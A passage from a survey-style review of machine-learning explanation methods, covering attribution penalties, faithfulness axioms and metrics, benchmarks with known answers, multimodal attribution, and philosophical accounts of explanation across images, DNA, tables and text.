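The network penalty has the most convincing result of the three from Erion and colleagues. They predicted how leukaemia cells from 218 patients would respond to 145 drugs, using a published graph of interactions between genes. The penalised network predicted the responses of new patients better than an ordinary network did (p = 0.002 over ten retrainings of each). Neither a random graph with the same number of links nor extra training without the penalty gave a significant improvement, so the biological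 links evidently helped. The most important genes also belonged to 155 known biological pathways, compared with 2 for the ordinary network. That difference is less informative, because the penalty spreads credit among linked genes, which makes whole pathways more likely to appear.

For the health table, networks predicted whether people would be alive ten years after a survey. The survey covered 13,000 people and 35 variables, but each network had only 100 people to train on and 100 more for choosing its settings. Over 200 repetitions, the sparsity penalty gave better predictions than the standard ways of making a network use fewer inputs. The scores were also more concentrated, but the networks were trained for that. The experiment supports using few columns when data are scarce, but doesn't show whether this would help with thousands of people. Erion and colleagues also wanted few columns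 because a model that needs fewer laboratory tests is cheaper to use.

The Fourier penalty raised accuracy on four DNA datasets by less than one percentage point each. It improved the stability of the attributions much more. For the protein SPI1, attributions from separately trained networks became more similar, with the similarity measure rising from 95.6 to 134.3. In artificial sequences with planted SPI1 motifs, the share of the total score that fell on the motifs rose from 0.22 to 0.66. On real data for the protein Nanog, TF-MoDISco found two known motifs that it had missed without the penalty.

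In two of the datasets, the penalty slightly reduced agreement with some of the marked regions for networks that predict only whether DNA is "bound" or "unbound" (or "open" or "closed"). Tseng and colleagues argue that these networks also use secondary motifs outside the regions, and report finding known motifs there. That explanation is reasonable, but if a better network can agree less with the marked regions, then higher agreement isn't strong evidence for the penalty.

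Tseng and colleagues also found that the penalty made networks rely less on how many Gs and Cs the surrounding DNA contained, even when those counts helped tell the sequences apart. This makes the motifs easier to see. But if a protein binds in DNA rich in G and C, as SP1 does, the penalty may remove useful evidence from the model because that evidence doesn't fit the expected form of explanation.

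Lei and colleagues tested the text penalty by training a selector and a predictor on beer reviews that rate appearance, smell and palate separately. For appearance, 96.3% of the selected words came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% for an attention model that selected about as many words. For palate, the figures were 80.2% and 65.3%. The selector recovered a known pattern without being shown which sentences were relevant, but any word in the right sentence counted as correct. Predictions from the selected words were nearly as accurate as those from the full text.

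On questions from a forum about the Ubuntu operating system, selecting about 12% of the words gave slightly better search results than using the whole question body (54.6 against 53.0). Lei and colleagues don't separate the effects of the two terms, so we can't tell from their results whether adjacent words were better than scattered ones. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) keeps the preference for short selections and lets the user specify how much text to select.

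### Moving a penalty to other data

Tseng and colleagues found that smoothness and sparsity penalties borrowed from other kinds of data worked less well than the Fourier penalty on networks that predict SPI1 binding, which suggests that the formulas reflect more than researchers' habits. With each weighted like the Fourier penalty, the explanations matched the binding regions about equally well (0.616 for smoothness, 0.619 for sparsity and 0.616 for Fourier), but both borrowed penalties gave significantly worse predictions. After the researchers tuned the weights to improve the predictions, the prediction loss was still higher (0.268 and 0.269, against 0.262 for Fourier), and the agreement with binding regions dropped to 0.601 and 0.597.

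The formulas suggest why. A motif has to stand out from its background, but the smoothness penalty increases at both edges of every motif. The sparsity penalty is lowest when a single base has the entire score, although a protein recognises several bases together. The Fourier penalty can be zero even if a sequence has many important motifs, as long as the scores rise and fall gradually.

This is good evidence that the structure of the data matters, though it comes from one protein and from the inventors of the Fourier penalty. The same experiments show that a network can make more accurate predictions while its explanations become less readable. A standard penalty on large weights improved predictions more than the Fourier penalty did, but the resulting network's attributions matched the binding regions less well (0.585) than those of a network with no penalty (0.595).

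### Can a penalty hide what the model uses?

A model could lower a penalty without changing what it relies on, most simply by shrinking the scores. Halving every score in the example above halves the smoothness penalty, though the pattern stays the same. Erion and colleagues prevented this by dividing the scores by their standard deviation before computing the penalty.

A network can also move the evidence to parts that the attribution method doesn't measure. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained classifiers of film reviews with a penalty when attention in the top layer differed from the words that people had marked. Agreement between that attention and the marked words rose from 35.6 to 78.6, where 100 is perfect. When measured with another attribution method, which follows the calculation through all the layers, agreement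 barely changed, from 58.5 to 58.4. The network seemed to have moved its use of other words to the lower layers.

The penalised classifiers nevertheless did somewhat better on reviews from other collections, mainly because fewer training runs went badly. Better predictions therefore don't prove that a model has started using the marked words. When Ferreira and colleagues applied a stricter penalty to attention across all the layers, the second method's agreement did rise, to 76.9, but the classifier's F1 on ordinary test reviews fell from 94.4 to 91.1.

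More recent results on text are also mixed. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) trained four language models to attend to marked words in 14 tasks. Average performance improved on six to eight of the tasks, depending on the model. The training penalty didn't guarantee that models with different random starting points would agree more.

Gradient penalties can also miss a feature that the model uses, because they control the slope only at the training examples. Suppose a tag in a photograph has a brightness t of either 0 or 1 in the training pictures, and adds 3t² − 2t³ to the output. The slope is zero at both values, so the penalty on the tag is zero, but changing t from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, prove a related result for a simplified model and conclude that such penalties work reliably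 only if the model is very smooth.

Despite these objections, a penalty can change the model itself. Erion and colleagues found that a penalised network's maps also looked clearer with integrated gradients and plain gradients, which they hadn't penalised. This is only a partial check, because those two methods and the penalised one all rely on gradients. Tseng and colleagues provide a stronger check, because they penalised gradients but measured the improvements with DeepSHAP, which is based on DeepLIFT. Rearranging scores alone also couldn't have made models more resistant to noise or improved their drug predictions. These models did change, but that doesn't show that they now use the evidence their maps highlight.

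Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) give an example of a misleading saliency map in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. Networks had to tell pictures with one cross from pictures with two, and in training the position of a small box indicated the answer. When the researchers reversed the box's position in new pictures, an ordinary network ranked them in exactly the wrong order. A network trained with everything outside the crosses scrambled did well, although its map still highlighted the box. On medical images, penalties helped when the training and test data differed, but a map's agreement with an expert's marks was not strongly related to the network's performance on new data.

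Heo and colleagues suggest altering the irrelevant features during training and requiring the model to keep making the right prediction. This controls the model's behaviour directly, without relying on an attribution. It works less well when there are many irrelevant features, because training can't cover all the possible alterations. Combining it with a gradient penalty worked best, with an error rate 20% to 90% lower than the best earlier method's.

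## Can one measure of quality serve every data type?

Smoothness and sparsity penalties concern the form of the scores, so smoothness suits photographs and sparsity suits some tables. Faithfulness doesn't depend on form and makes as much sense for a pixel as for a word, a column or a DNA base, so it is the obvious candidate for a standard that works on any input.

### Axioms that fit any input

Integrated gradients and Shapley values both rest on axioms, which are properties that any reasonable list of scores should have. Sarpong and Commey compare the main attribution methods by the axioms they satisfy, including these five:

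- Completeness: the scores add up to the prediction minus the prediction for the baseline.
- Sensitivity: a part that changes the prediction gets a score other than zero, and a part that has no effect gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two models that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however they calculate it.
- Symmetry: two parts that play identical roles get equal scores.
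- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

The axioms treat the input as a list of numbers, so they apply to pixels as well as to blood pressures. In Sarpong and Commey's comparison, integrated gradients and exact Shapley values satisfy all five axioms, while guided backpropagation satisfies none.

These axioms still don't determine the scores, since integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy all five but give different scores for min(x₁, x₂). A method can also satisfy an axiom for something other than the model. The conditional Shapley value gave credit to the property-tax column, which the model didn't use. This doesn't violate the sensitivity axiom, because for Shapley values the axiom applies to the expected prediction v(S), which that column did change.

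### What the axioms leave open

Sarpong and Commey identify five choices behind attribution methods: what it means for part of the input to be absent, what to compare the input with, which path to take between the two, which altered copies count as nearby, and what quantity to pass backwards through the network. Each method involves some of these choices, but not all.

Their framework takes the parts of the input as given, so someone also has to choose the unit. The earlier classifier gave "not good" a 0.90 probability of being negative, "not" alone 0.60, "good" alone 0.10 and an empty text 0.50. If the units are words, the Shapley value is 0.45 for "not" and −0.05 for "good". If the phrase is one unit, its score is 0.40. Both explanations add up to 0.40 and satisfy every axiom, but only the first includes a separate score for "good".

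The baseline, or comparison point, matters as much. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which integrated gradients with a baseline of zero and with an average baseline disagreed on the sign of most scores, for the same model and input. They don't count this as a failure, because using a different baseline means asking a different question. They object only when researchers leave the baseline unreported or present the result as the one true explanation.

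Measures of faithfulness leave similar choices open. One of the most general is infidelity:

infidelity = average of (change predicted by the scores − actual change in the output)²

Infidelity is an average over a chosen set of changes to the input. The formula works for any data, but the choice of changes can decide the result. For the classifier that needed only the cow or the grass, removing one part at a time gave both a score of zero. If the set contains only single removals, these scores predict every change correctly and infidelity is 0. If it contains only the removal of both parts together, the scores predict no change but the output falls by 0.85, so infidelity is 0.72.

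### More than 400 measures

Many measures need something besides the model and the scores, and this limits where researchers can use them.

| Measure | Where it is common | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, IoU with a box | images | a region that people marked |
| Word-by-word F1 | text | words that people marked |
| Insertion and deletion curves | images | a fill |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | text, graphs | a fill and a size for the selection |
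| Infidelity | several data types | a set of changes to the input |
| Maximum sensitivity (how far the scores move when the input changes slightly) | several data types | a limit on the size of the change |
| Study of people doing a task | tables, text | people and a task |

The first two measures can't be used on data without marked regions. Most of the others can, but a fill or a "slight change" means something different for a pixel than for a DNA base, so an infidelity of 0.1 on photographs isn't comparable with 0.1 on genomes.

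According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, *Unifying VXAI*, a 2026 review by Dembinsky and colleagues, found more than 400 evaluation metrics in 41 families and five broad categories. Dembinsky and colleagues called faithfulness the "foundation of the entire evaluation process", so researchers seem to agree more about what to measure than about how to measure it. Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that popular faithfulness metrics correlate only weakly with each other, and that the method ranked first by one metric is often ranked last by another.

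### What no attribution method can do

Some of the disagreement is unavoidable. According to Sarpong and Commey's summary, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

A one-input model shows how two such requirements can conflict. Let f(x) = x(3 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output is 2 and the baseline output is 0, so completeness requires a score of 2. But raising x to 2.1 lowers the output to 1.89, so the score must be negative if its sign is to show the effect of a small increase. No method can meet both requirements.

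An attribution method can still meet either requirement here, and researchers can check how well it does so, which means the result doesn't make all methods equally good or bad. Researchers can also skip the attribution and try x = 2.1. The conflict comes from using one number to answer two questions, whether x is the brightness of a pixel or the dose of a drug. A common standard is therefore possible only for explanations meant to answer the same question.

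### Known answers for silhouettes, outlines and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues come closest to applying one standard to several kinds of data. They extend the FunnyBirds test, which removes a part of the input and treats the fall in the model's output as that part's true importance. They then check whether attribution methods recover this importance.

For images, they turned each bird into a black-and-white silhouette of 256 by 256 pixels. They kept 47 of the 50 species because some differed only in colour, which a silhouette doesn't show. To remove a wing, they set its pixels to the background value.

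For time series, they traced the outline of each silhouette and recorded the distance from the silhouette's centre to up to 1,251 points along the outline, in order. A wing then corresponds to a stretch of the series. They removed parts from the picture before tracing the outline, and kept the original centre so that the distances remained comparable.

For tables, they used three columns with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label was positive if

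0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

A column's true importance is the fall in the output when its value drops by one step. Unlike removing the column, this avoids impossible rows and needs no baseline.

Each kind of data had its own model, and the F1 score was 0.89 for silhouettes, 0.63 for time series and 0.98 for tables. The low score for time series doesn't invalidate the test, because the explanations only have to match what the model does.

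The main measure is similarity. It scales the true and estimated importances so that each list adds up to 1, then sums the smaller of the two values for each part. If the true shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a method gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the similarity is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6. A perfect match scores 1. The second measure, AUC, shows how well the method's scores separate important places from random ones, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC applies only to data with an order in space or time.

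The nine methods include LORE, which learns rules from altered copies of a row, and two versions of T-SHAP, which calculates Shapley values for time windows.

| Method | Silhouettes: similarity | Silhouettes: AUC | Time series: similarity | Time series: AUC | Tables: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | – | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | – | – | 0.642 |
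| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | – | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.646 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | 0.709 | – |
| T-SHAP, sliding window | – | – | 0.424 | 0.490 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | – | 0.386 | 0.490 | – |
| LORE | – | – | – | – | 0.784 |

The ranking of methods doesn't hold across data types, judging by the two methods that ran on all three. KernelSHAP had a higher similarity than LIME on silhouettes and tables, but a far lower one on time series. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that explanation quality depends heavily on the type of data and the method of evaluation.

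The evidence is stronger for the evaluation than for the data. On silhouettes, LIME came last by similarity but first by both AUC and Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises very low scores on important parts. Similarity scores on silhouettes also varied widely between pictures, with a standard deviation of about 0.43 for the three gradient-based methods. Since the scores can only range from 0 to 1, many maps must have been either almost right or almost entirely wrong, so differences of a few hundredths between methods mean little.

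On tables, the definition of importance almost guaranteed that gradients would score best. Lowering a column by 0.01 changes the output by about 0.01 times the slope, which is what a gradient score measures. By this definition, the tiny gradient score for 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, a standard example of a misleading score, would be correct. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and KernelSHAP all compared each value with zero, so they may have been good measures of a different quantity, the effect of each value relative to zero.

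The settings also differed: on silhouettes, LIME used 1,500 altered copies per picture and KernelSHAP only 25. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP failed on time series because it scored each step separately, and they mention its simplified set of comparison series as another possible cause. Separate scoring can't be the whole reason, because LIME ran with its settings for tables, which also treat each step as a separate column.

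### Unit tests for explanations

Researchers had already tried to test explanations of several data types together. M4, a benchmark from 2023, covered images and text. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compares such tools and lists M4 as having both real and synthetic data, but known answers for only part of the data.

Lee and colleagues wanted models whose workings they knew in advance, so for tables they set the weights of small neural networks by hand. Each network did one simple thing, such as adding up its inputs or computing a logical "and". In one test, a column cancels the effect of another, as when a normal temperature is no longer reassuring because the patient has just taken a fever drug.

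Integrated gradients had an error of 0 on six of the eight table tests reported for these networks. Their error was 0.175 on the cancelling columns, because the cancellation pushed the gradients inside the network to zero. A sampled version of the Shapley value, which tries many combinations of columns, had an error of 0.055.

For text, Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give one fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word, so the trigger word is the correct explanation of that response. Removing one word at a time put all of the score on the trigger word (1.000), while sampled Shapley values put 0.669 on it, LIME 0.367, KernelSHAP 0.135 and integrated gradients 0.040. Lee and colleagues point out that integrated gradients follows a straight line from baseline to input, which makes little sense for text because there is nothing halfway between two words.

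Integrated gradients satisfy the same axioms on text as on tables, so checking the axioms would not have revealed this failure. The test also favored removing single words, because only one word mattered and nothing else could take its place. No method scored above 0.078 on a second version of the model, which responded to the trigger less reliably. The ranking stayed the same, but the known answer is also less certain if the trigger doesn't always cause the response.

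The image test pasted shapes onto textured backgrounds and measured how much of the score fell inside the shape. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, integrated gradients put 95% inside the shape for a convolutional network and 68% for a vision transformer, which can relate distant patches of a picture from the start. Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer's design caused the difference. But they trained the image networks on examples instead of setting the weights by hand, so these percentages can't show whether the transformer used more of the background or the method explained it less accurately, which makes the tables a firmer test.

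### A picture with a caption

A common standard is hardest to apply when a single prediction depends on several kinds of data. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) argues that researchers should stop explaining such models with a separate map for each kind. In one example, a model predicts pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes. A heatmap highlights hazy areas of the lung, and a text explanation highlights "cough". Both look sensible, but they would look just as sensible if the model had ignored the X-ray.

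An invented example shows what separate maps miss. Someone posts a photograph of heavy rain with the caption "Lovely weather". Neither the photograph nor the caption is sarcastic alone. One classifier detects the contradiction between them. Another has learned that sarcastic posts often show rain and often contain the word "lovely", and it adds up these two hints. Their probabilities for "sarcastic" are:

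| Input | Detects the contradiction | Adds up two hints |
|---|---|---|
| photograph and caption | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| photograph only | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| caption only | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A heatmap would highlight the rain for both classifiers, and a text explanation would highlight "lovely". Shapley values can't separate them either, since the photograph and the caption each score 0.20 in both cases. The difference appears only in the interaction, the effect that belongs to the combination, as with "not good":

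interaction = f(both) − f(photograph) − f(caption) + f(neither)

This is 0.90 − 0.50 − 0.50 + 0.50 = 0.40 for the classifier that detects the contradiction, and 0.90 − 0.70 − 0.70 + 0.50 = 0 for the other. Replacing the rain with sunshine should make the first classifier label the post as sincere, but would only remove one of the cues the second one uses.

The problem is worse for inputs that combine images and text than for words alone, because a heatmap and a set of highlighted words have no common scale. The brightest pixel and the darkest highlight may have affected the prediction by very different amounts.

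Agarwal proposes three requirements for explanations of mixed inputs. Removing one kind of input should show how it affects the explanation of the others. The explanation should account for what the model gains by combining the inputs, and it should stay nearly the same when any input changes slightly. These aims are sensible, although his paper is mainly an argument supported by examples. A hospital could also address the X-ray case more simply by blanking the X-ray and seeing whether the prediction changes.

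Current practice falls some way short of these requirements. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed studies published between January 2020 and early 2024 that explained attention-based models of this kind. Most dealt with images and text together, or with text alone, and the most common explanations used attention. The review found that evaluation of these explanations was largely unsystematic.

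### Words, layout and image in one document

A scanned invoice combines words, their order, their position on the page and the image of the page. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 explanation methods on four models that read such documents, using 17 metrics and eight datasets. The models classified documents, labelled words such as the items on a receipt, or answered questions about a page.

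They used whole words as the unit for text, order and layout, and square patches for the image. To put the scores on one scale, they added them up within each unit and reduced the totals for larger units. A short word consists of 768 numbers inside the model, and a patch of 16 by 16 pixels in three colours also has 768, so the two count equally. The weight of a word relative to a patch therefore depends partly on the size of the network. If another model used 1,024 numbers per word, the same rule would reduce every word's score by a quarter relative to a patch.

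They chose the fills by experiment, using each candidate to replace between 10% and 80% of the units at random and measuring how much the model's performance dropped. They kept the fill that lowered performance least, reasoning that every fill removes information and that any extra drop probably comes from strange inputs. For one model, LayoutLMv3, they chose a mask token for words and an average image for patches. Sokol and Flach had used nearly the opposite reasoning when they rejected the mean colour of each segment because it changed predictions too little. A fill can have little effect because it looks natural or because it leaves the evidence in place, and neither experiment distinguishes between these causes.

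Occlusion, which covers a small window of the input at a time and records the change in output, was the best method overall. Raw attention weights and integrated gradients also did well, and the simplest gradient methods came near the bottom on most metrics. Many of the differences weren't statistically significant. Five of the faithfulness metrics agreed closely, which is encouraging. But every metric that needed fill values to replace parts of the input used the same ones as the explanation methods. This favors occlusion, which works by covering parts of the input with those values.

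Two metrics apply to every kind of input but failed to separate good explanations from bad ones. Monotonicity, which checks whether the output changes steadily as parts of the input disappear, was almost always 0 because a little noise is enough to make the check fail. Infidelity, the general formula from above, gave nearly the same value for almost every method.

The three best methods also disagreed about which input mattered. Saifullah and colleagues applied them to LayoutLMv3 on RVL-CDIP, a large collection of scanned documents, and counted how many of the top 10% of units came from each kind of input. Up to 80% of the units ranked highest by attention came from the image. Integrated gradients pointed mainly to the text. Occlusion favoured the image but gave text and layout a moderate share.

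All three could be partly right. BERT, which uses only the words and their order, classified 89.70% of these documents correctly, compared with 94.12% for LayoutLMv3. The words are evidently enough for most documents, and the image may often be enough too. If either is enough on its own, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them, as with the cow and the grass.

### Which input decided?

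Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, report the interaction as a separate score. Their method, counterfactual modality attribution, explains classifiers that take an image and a text:

1. Search for a similar image and text that together change the predicted class. Two generative models propose the edits, and the classifier's own scores guide the search.
2. Run the classifier on the four combinations of original and edited image with original and edited text.
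3. Calculate the image's effect, the text's effect and the interaction, as in the table of sarcastic posts, with the edited pair in place of "neither".

The edited image-caption pair supplies both the replacement for removed content and the baseline for comparison, so nobody has to choose a grey square or a blank caption for these purposes. The result depends instead on which edits the search finds.

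To test the method, Hasić and colleagues paired pictures of coloured digits with short texts containing another number. One classifier had to name the digit in the picture and another the number in the text, so each needed only one source. On 100 inputs for each classifier, the method always identified the right source. It assigned an average of 87.7% of the total effect to the image for the first classifier and 88.5% to the text for the second. InterSHAP, an existing method that also separates the interaction, identified the right source every time too. KernelSHAP did so for only 40% of inputs to the text classifier. MM-SHAP, which adds up Shapley values for each kind of input, did so for only 28% of inputs to the image classifier.

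These percentages, and therefore whether two inputs count as "working together", also depend on the scale used to measure the output. Hasić and colleagues use log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the predicted class. On that scale, the four outputs of the classifier that adds up two hints about sarcasm become 2.20, 0.85, 0.85 and 0. Its interaction rises from zero to 0.50, or 23% of the total.

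The method's clearest advantage is in showing what to look at. Hasić and colleagues trained classifiers to rely on planted clues, such as a hospital marker that appeared on 6% of chest X-rays and indicated "abnormal". The marker raised the image's average share from 18.8% to 77.7%, and the method flagged such unusual shares for review. Both the method and InterSHAP perfectly separated predictions that followed the marker from ordinary ones (an AUC of 1.000). But the method's edits matched the marker's location with an IoU of 0.84, compared with 0.15 for the best of the other methods. The test groups were small, with at most ten X-ray cases of each kind.

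They also applied the method to a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, on 47 published dermatology cases. As the written descriptions got longer, the text's average share rose from 29.8% to 52.7% and the image's fell from 41.8% to 16.1%. The interaction between the two accounted for 28% to 38%, so explaining the photograph and the description separately would have left out about a third of the measured effect. Nobody knows the correct shares for this model, though longer descriptions plausibly matter more.

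A flag means only that a prediction relied on its inputs in an unusual way. There could be a good reason for this, such as a rare disease that shows up clearly on an X-ray. But if a classifier used the hospital marker in most of its predictions, relying on the marker would be normal, and the method might flag none of them.

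## Does the difference come from the data, the reader or the purpose?

Researchers can ask whether an explanation is faithful for any kind of data, but they expect an image explanation to show an object, a DNA explanation to show a motif, and a table explanation to show neither. The difference could come from the form of the data, the reader, or the question the reader wants answered. These usually change together. Moving from holiday photographs to DNA also changes the readers from ordinary viewers to biologists, and the question from "what is in this picture?" to "how does this cell work?" To separate their effects, we need cases in which only one changes.

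### The form of the data

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, come closest to saying that the difference comes from the data. They write that some types of data are easier for people to interpret than others, and that tables are the most understandable format. They add that images and texts may be even easier for the human brain, but a program first has to turn them into lists of numbers, which are harder to interpret. For example, a person can follow a short decision tree based on age and debt, but not one based on the brightness of individual pixels.

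They say a suitable explanation depends on the reader's expertise and the time available as well as the data, since someone facing a disaster needs a simpler explanation than someone considering a loan. They knew of no work on interpretability for data other than images, texts and tables, although the DeepLIFT paper had included tests on DNA a year earlier.

### The reader

Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, put the reader first. They define explainability as

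explainability = reasoning(transparency | background knowledge)

Transparency here means information about how the model works, and the vertical bar means "given". Readers reason about this information using what they already know, and the explanation succeeds if they understand. A small decision tree can work as an explanation for someone who knows how to read a tree and what its columns mean. A huge tree is just as open to inspection, but few people can reason about it, so a program has to extract something shorter.

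Even a small decision tree can mislead readers. Sokol and Flach cite a study in which people without technical training believed that the column at the top of a tree was the most important one. The tree represented the model accurately, but readers drew a false conclusion from it.

Sokol and Flach think an inaccurate explanation can be good if it helps the reader understand. Their example is an underground map, which distorts distances but still helps passengers. The map is accurate about what passengers need, though, which is the order of the stations and where the lines meet. An attribution that highlights the cow when the classifier relied on the grass is wrong about what the reader wanted to know.

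Readers also tend to think they understand more than they do. Sokol and Flach therefore want researchers to test understanding by questioning readers, as a teacher would, rather than relying on whether they complete a task. They also concede that the data matter. For tables, they favour models that are readable by design, but they think such models may be impossible for images and sounds.

### The question

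The philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, argues that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, such as "Why is this conductor warped?" According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the answer depends on the contrast (why this conductor and not that one, or why now and not before) and on the relevance relation, which is the kind of answer wanted, such as a cause or a function. The wording of the question leaves both open.

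The contrast can change an attribution even when the photograph, the classifier and the reader stay the same. Suppose an invented classifier adds up points for "cow", "horse" and "camel" and picks the animal with the most. Its points for one photograph are:

| Part | Cow | Horse | Camel | Cow rather than horse | Cow rather than camel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| horns | 2 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| grass | 2 | 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 |

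The horns alone explain why the classifier chose "cow" rather than "horse", but the grass matters more to why it chose "cow" rather than "camel". A faithful map for the first question would have its entire score inside a box around the cow, while an equally faithful map for the second would have only 3/8 of its score there.

*Explainable AI* (2017) says that most researchers who study explanation think all why-questions have the form "Why P rather than Q?" Such questions can be easier to answer because one needs to know only the difference between the two cases, not every cause. Miller's review of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), adds that people rarely expect a complete list of causes, and that when explaining something, they adapt the explanation to what they think the listener believes. The review therefore supports the view that the reader matters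 as well as the question.

Murdoch and colleagues also judge relevance by the audience and the problem together. They write that a doctor diagnosing one patient needs different information from an engineer checking whether an image classifier discriminates by race.

Not everyone accepts that explanations need a contrast. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben's view that traditional theories of explanation can deal with contrasts, so no special contrastive theory is needed. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) gives the example of someone who asks which of their details led to a decision. The answer partly explains the decision without comparing it with anything. A contrast can also leave out what most needs explaining. An applicant who asks what to change takes the bank's model for granted, when it might be better to ask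 why the bank uses that model.

### Can any answer count?

If the context determines which answers are relevant, an explanation might be whatever someone will accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised this objection to van Fraassen's account. They argue that it places no limit on what can count as relevant, so the positions of the stars could "explain" when a person died. A defender can reply that current science rules out astrology. The Encyclopedia calls this reply plausible, but notes that we would then rely mostly on accepted science to decide which answers are relevant, when people had hoped a theory of explanation would do that.

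Van Fraassen's best-known example raises a similar problem. The height of a tower explains the length of its shadow. But the owner is said to have built the tower that high so that its shadow would cover a certain terrace, so the shadow also seems to explain the height. Kitcher and Salmon answer that the owner's desire for the shadow, not the shadow itself, explains the height. Changing the question brings in a different cause, but the shadow is still an effect of the height.

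What a machine-learning model does can limit which answers are acceptable. Räz considers an applicant who asks which similar inputs would have reversed a decision. The answer has to depend on where the model draws the line between yes and no, whoever is asking. A reader can choose whether to ask about horses or camels, but the answer can't cite grass if the classifier doesn't use it.

### The same kind of picture with another reader or label

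Everyday photographs and microscope slides of tissue are both grids of pixels. Almost anyone can tell whether a heatmap covers a cow, but few people other than pathologists can tell whether it covers a tumour. A pathologist can outline the tumour before anyone trains a model, and a program can then compare the heatmap with the outline, as it would with a box around a cow. The two kinds of image need different readers to judge the explanation by eye, but the localisation criterion works for both.

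The label can change while the slide and the pathologist stay the same. For example, researchers also train networks to predict from a slide whether a tumour carries a particular genetic mutation. Pathologists generally can't see a mutation under the microscope, so they can't outline the evidence for it. They could outline the whole tumour, but a heatmap that fell inside it would show only that the network had used the tumour. A biologist might use the highlighted cells to form a hypothesis about what the mutation does to tissue, then test it in the laboratory. The data here are an image, but biologists treat an unfamiliar DNA motif the same way.

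### One credit model, several explanations

A loan model lets us keep the data and the model fixed while the reader changes. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, describe a bank with several kinds of reader:

- A loan officer checking an approval sees similar applicants whom the bank also approved.
- A refused applicant sees a few factors that could change the decision.
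- An executive sees a simpler model that approximates the whole system.

A regulator, they add, would also want to understand the whole system, to check that it complies with the law.

*An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024) divides credit explanations in nearly the same way, with general rules for data scientists, typical cases for loan officers and contrasts for customers. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) likewise says that a comparison with a similar applicant might help an engineer but is of little or no use to the person refused. These assignments are sensible, but Arya and colleagues present theirs as a scenario rather than a study of what bank staff and applicants found useful.

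The invented bank from earlier shows how different two correct explanations can be. The refused applicant can get the loan by paying off $6,000 of debt, so it is useful to tell her that. An auditor may instead want to know why young applicants get low scores. The average applicant under 25 scores 50 points less than the average applicant. Income accounts for 24 of those points, years in the current job for 16, missed payments for 6 and debt for 4. The auditor would probably question the use of years in the job, because a 20-year-old can't have spent ten years in one. Both explanations follow from the same formula, so they meet Murdoch and colleagues' requirement that different interpretations of one model be consistent.

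This difference comes mainly from purpose, although it looks like a difference between readers. If the bank refused the auditor a loan, she would want the same kind of explanation as the applicant.

The reader still matters when the question is the same. Räz points out that a layperson and an expert can need different answers to it, because the layperson can't follow the expert's. A simplified answer may mislead if nobody says what it leaves out, but listing every omission can overwhelm the reader. He suggests giving the layperson a simplified answer along with an expert's guidance, which is better but takes more resources.

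In *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction*, Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023) sort 89 publications by type of data, including text, images and health records. But whatever the data, they want researchers to ask the same questions, such as whether a clinician has validated the explanations and how the model will benefit patients.

### One table in three formats

We can test whether the encoding matters by keeping the content fixed and changing only how the model receives it. Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues (2026) did this with tables in *VITAB-A*. They used an existing set of questions with annotations marking the table cells that support each answer. They presented 200 tables in each of three formats: images, Markdown (plain text laid out in rows and columns) and JSON (a text format that records structure with nested brackets).

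The models received a question and its correct answer, and had to name the supporting cells by coordinates such as E7. In a separate test, they had to answer the questions themselves. The table shows averages for four models with about four billion parameters each, over three prompt styles.

| Format | Answered correctly | Cited the right cells | Right row | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 55.16% | 0.88% | 5.93% | 26.15% |
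| Markdown | 55.08% | 25.55% | 71.63% | 30.03% |
| Image | 48.66% | 33.89% | 61.04% | 44.20% |

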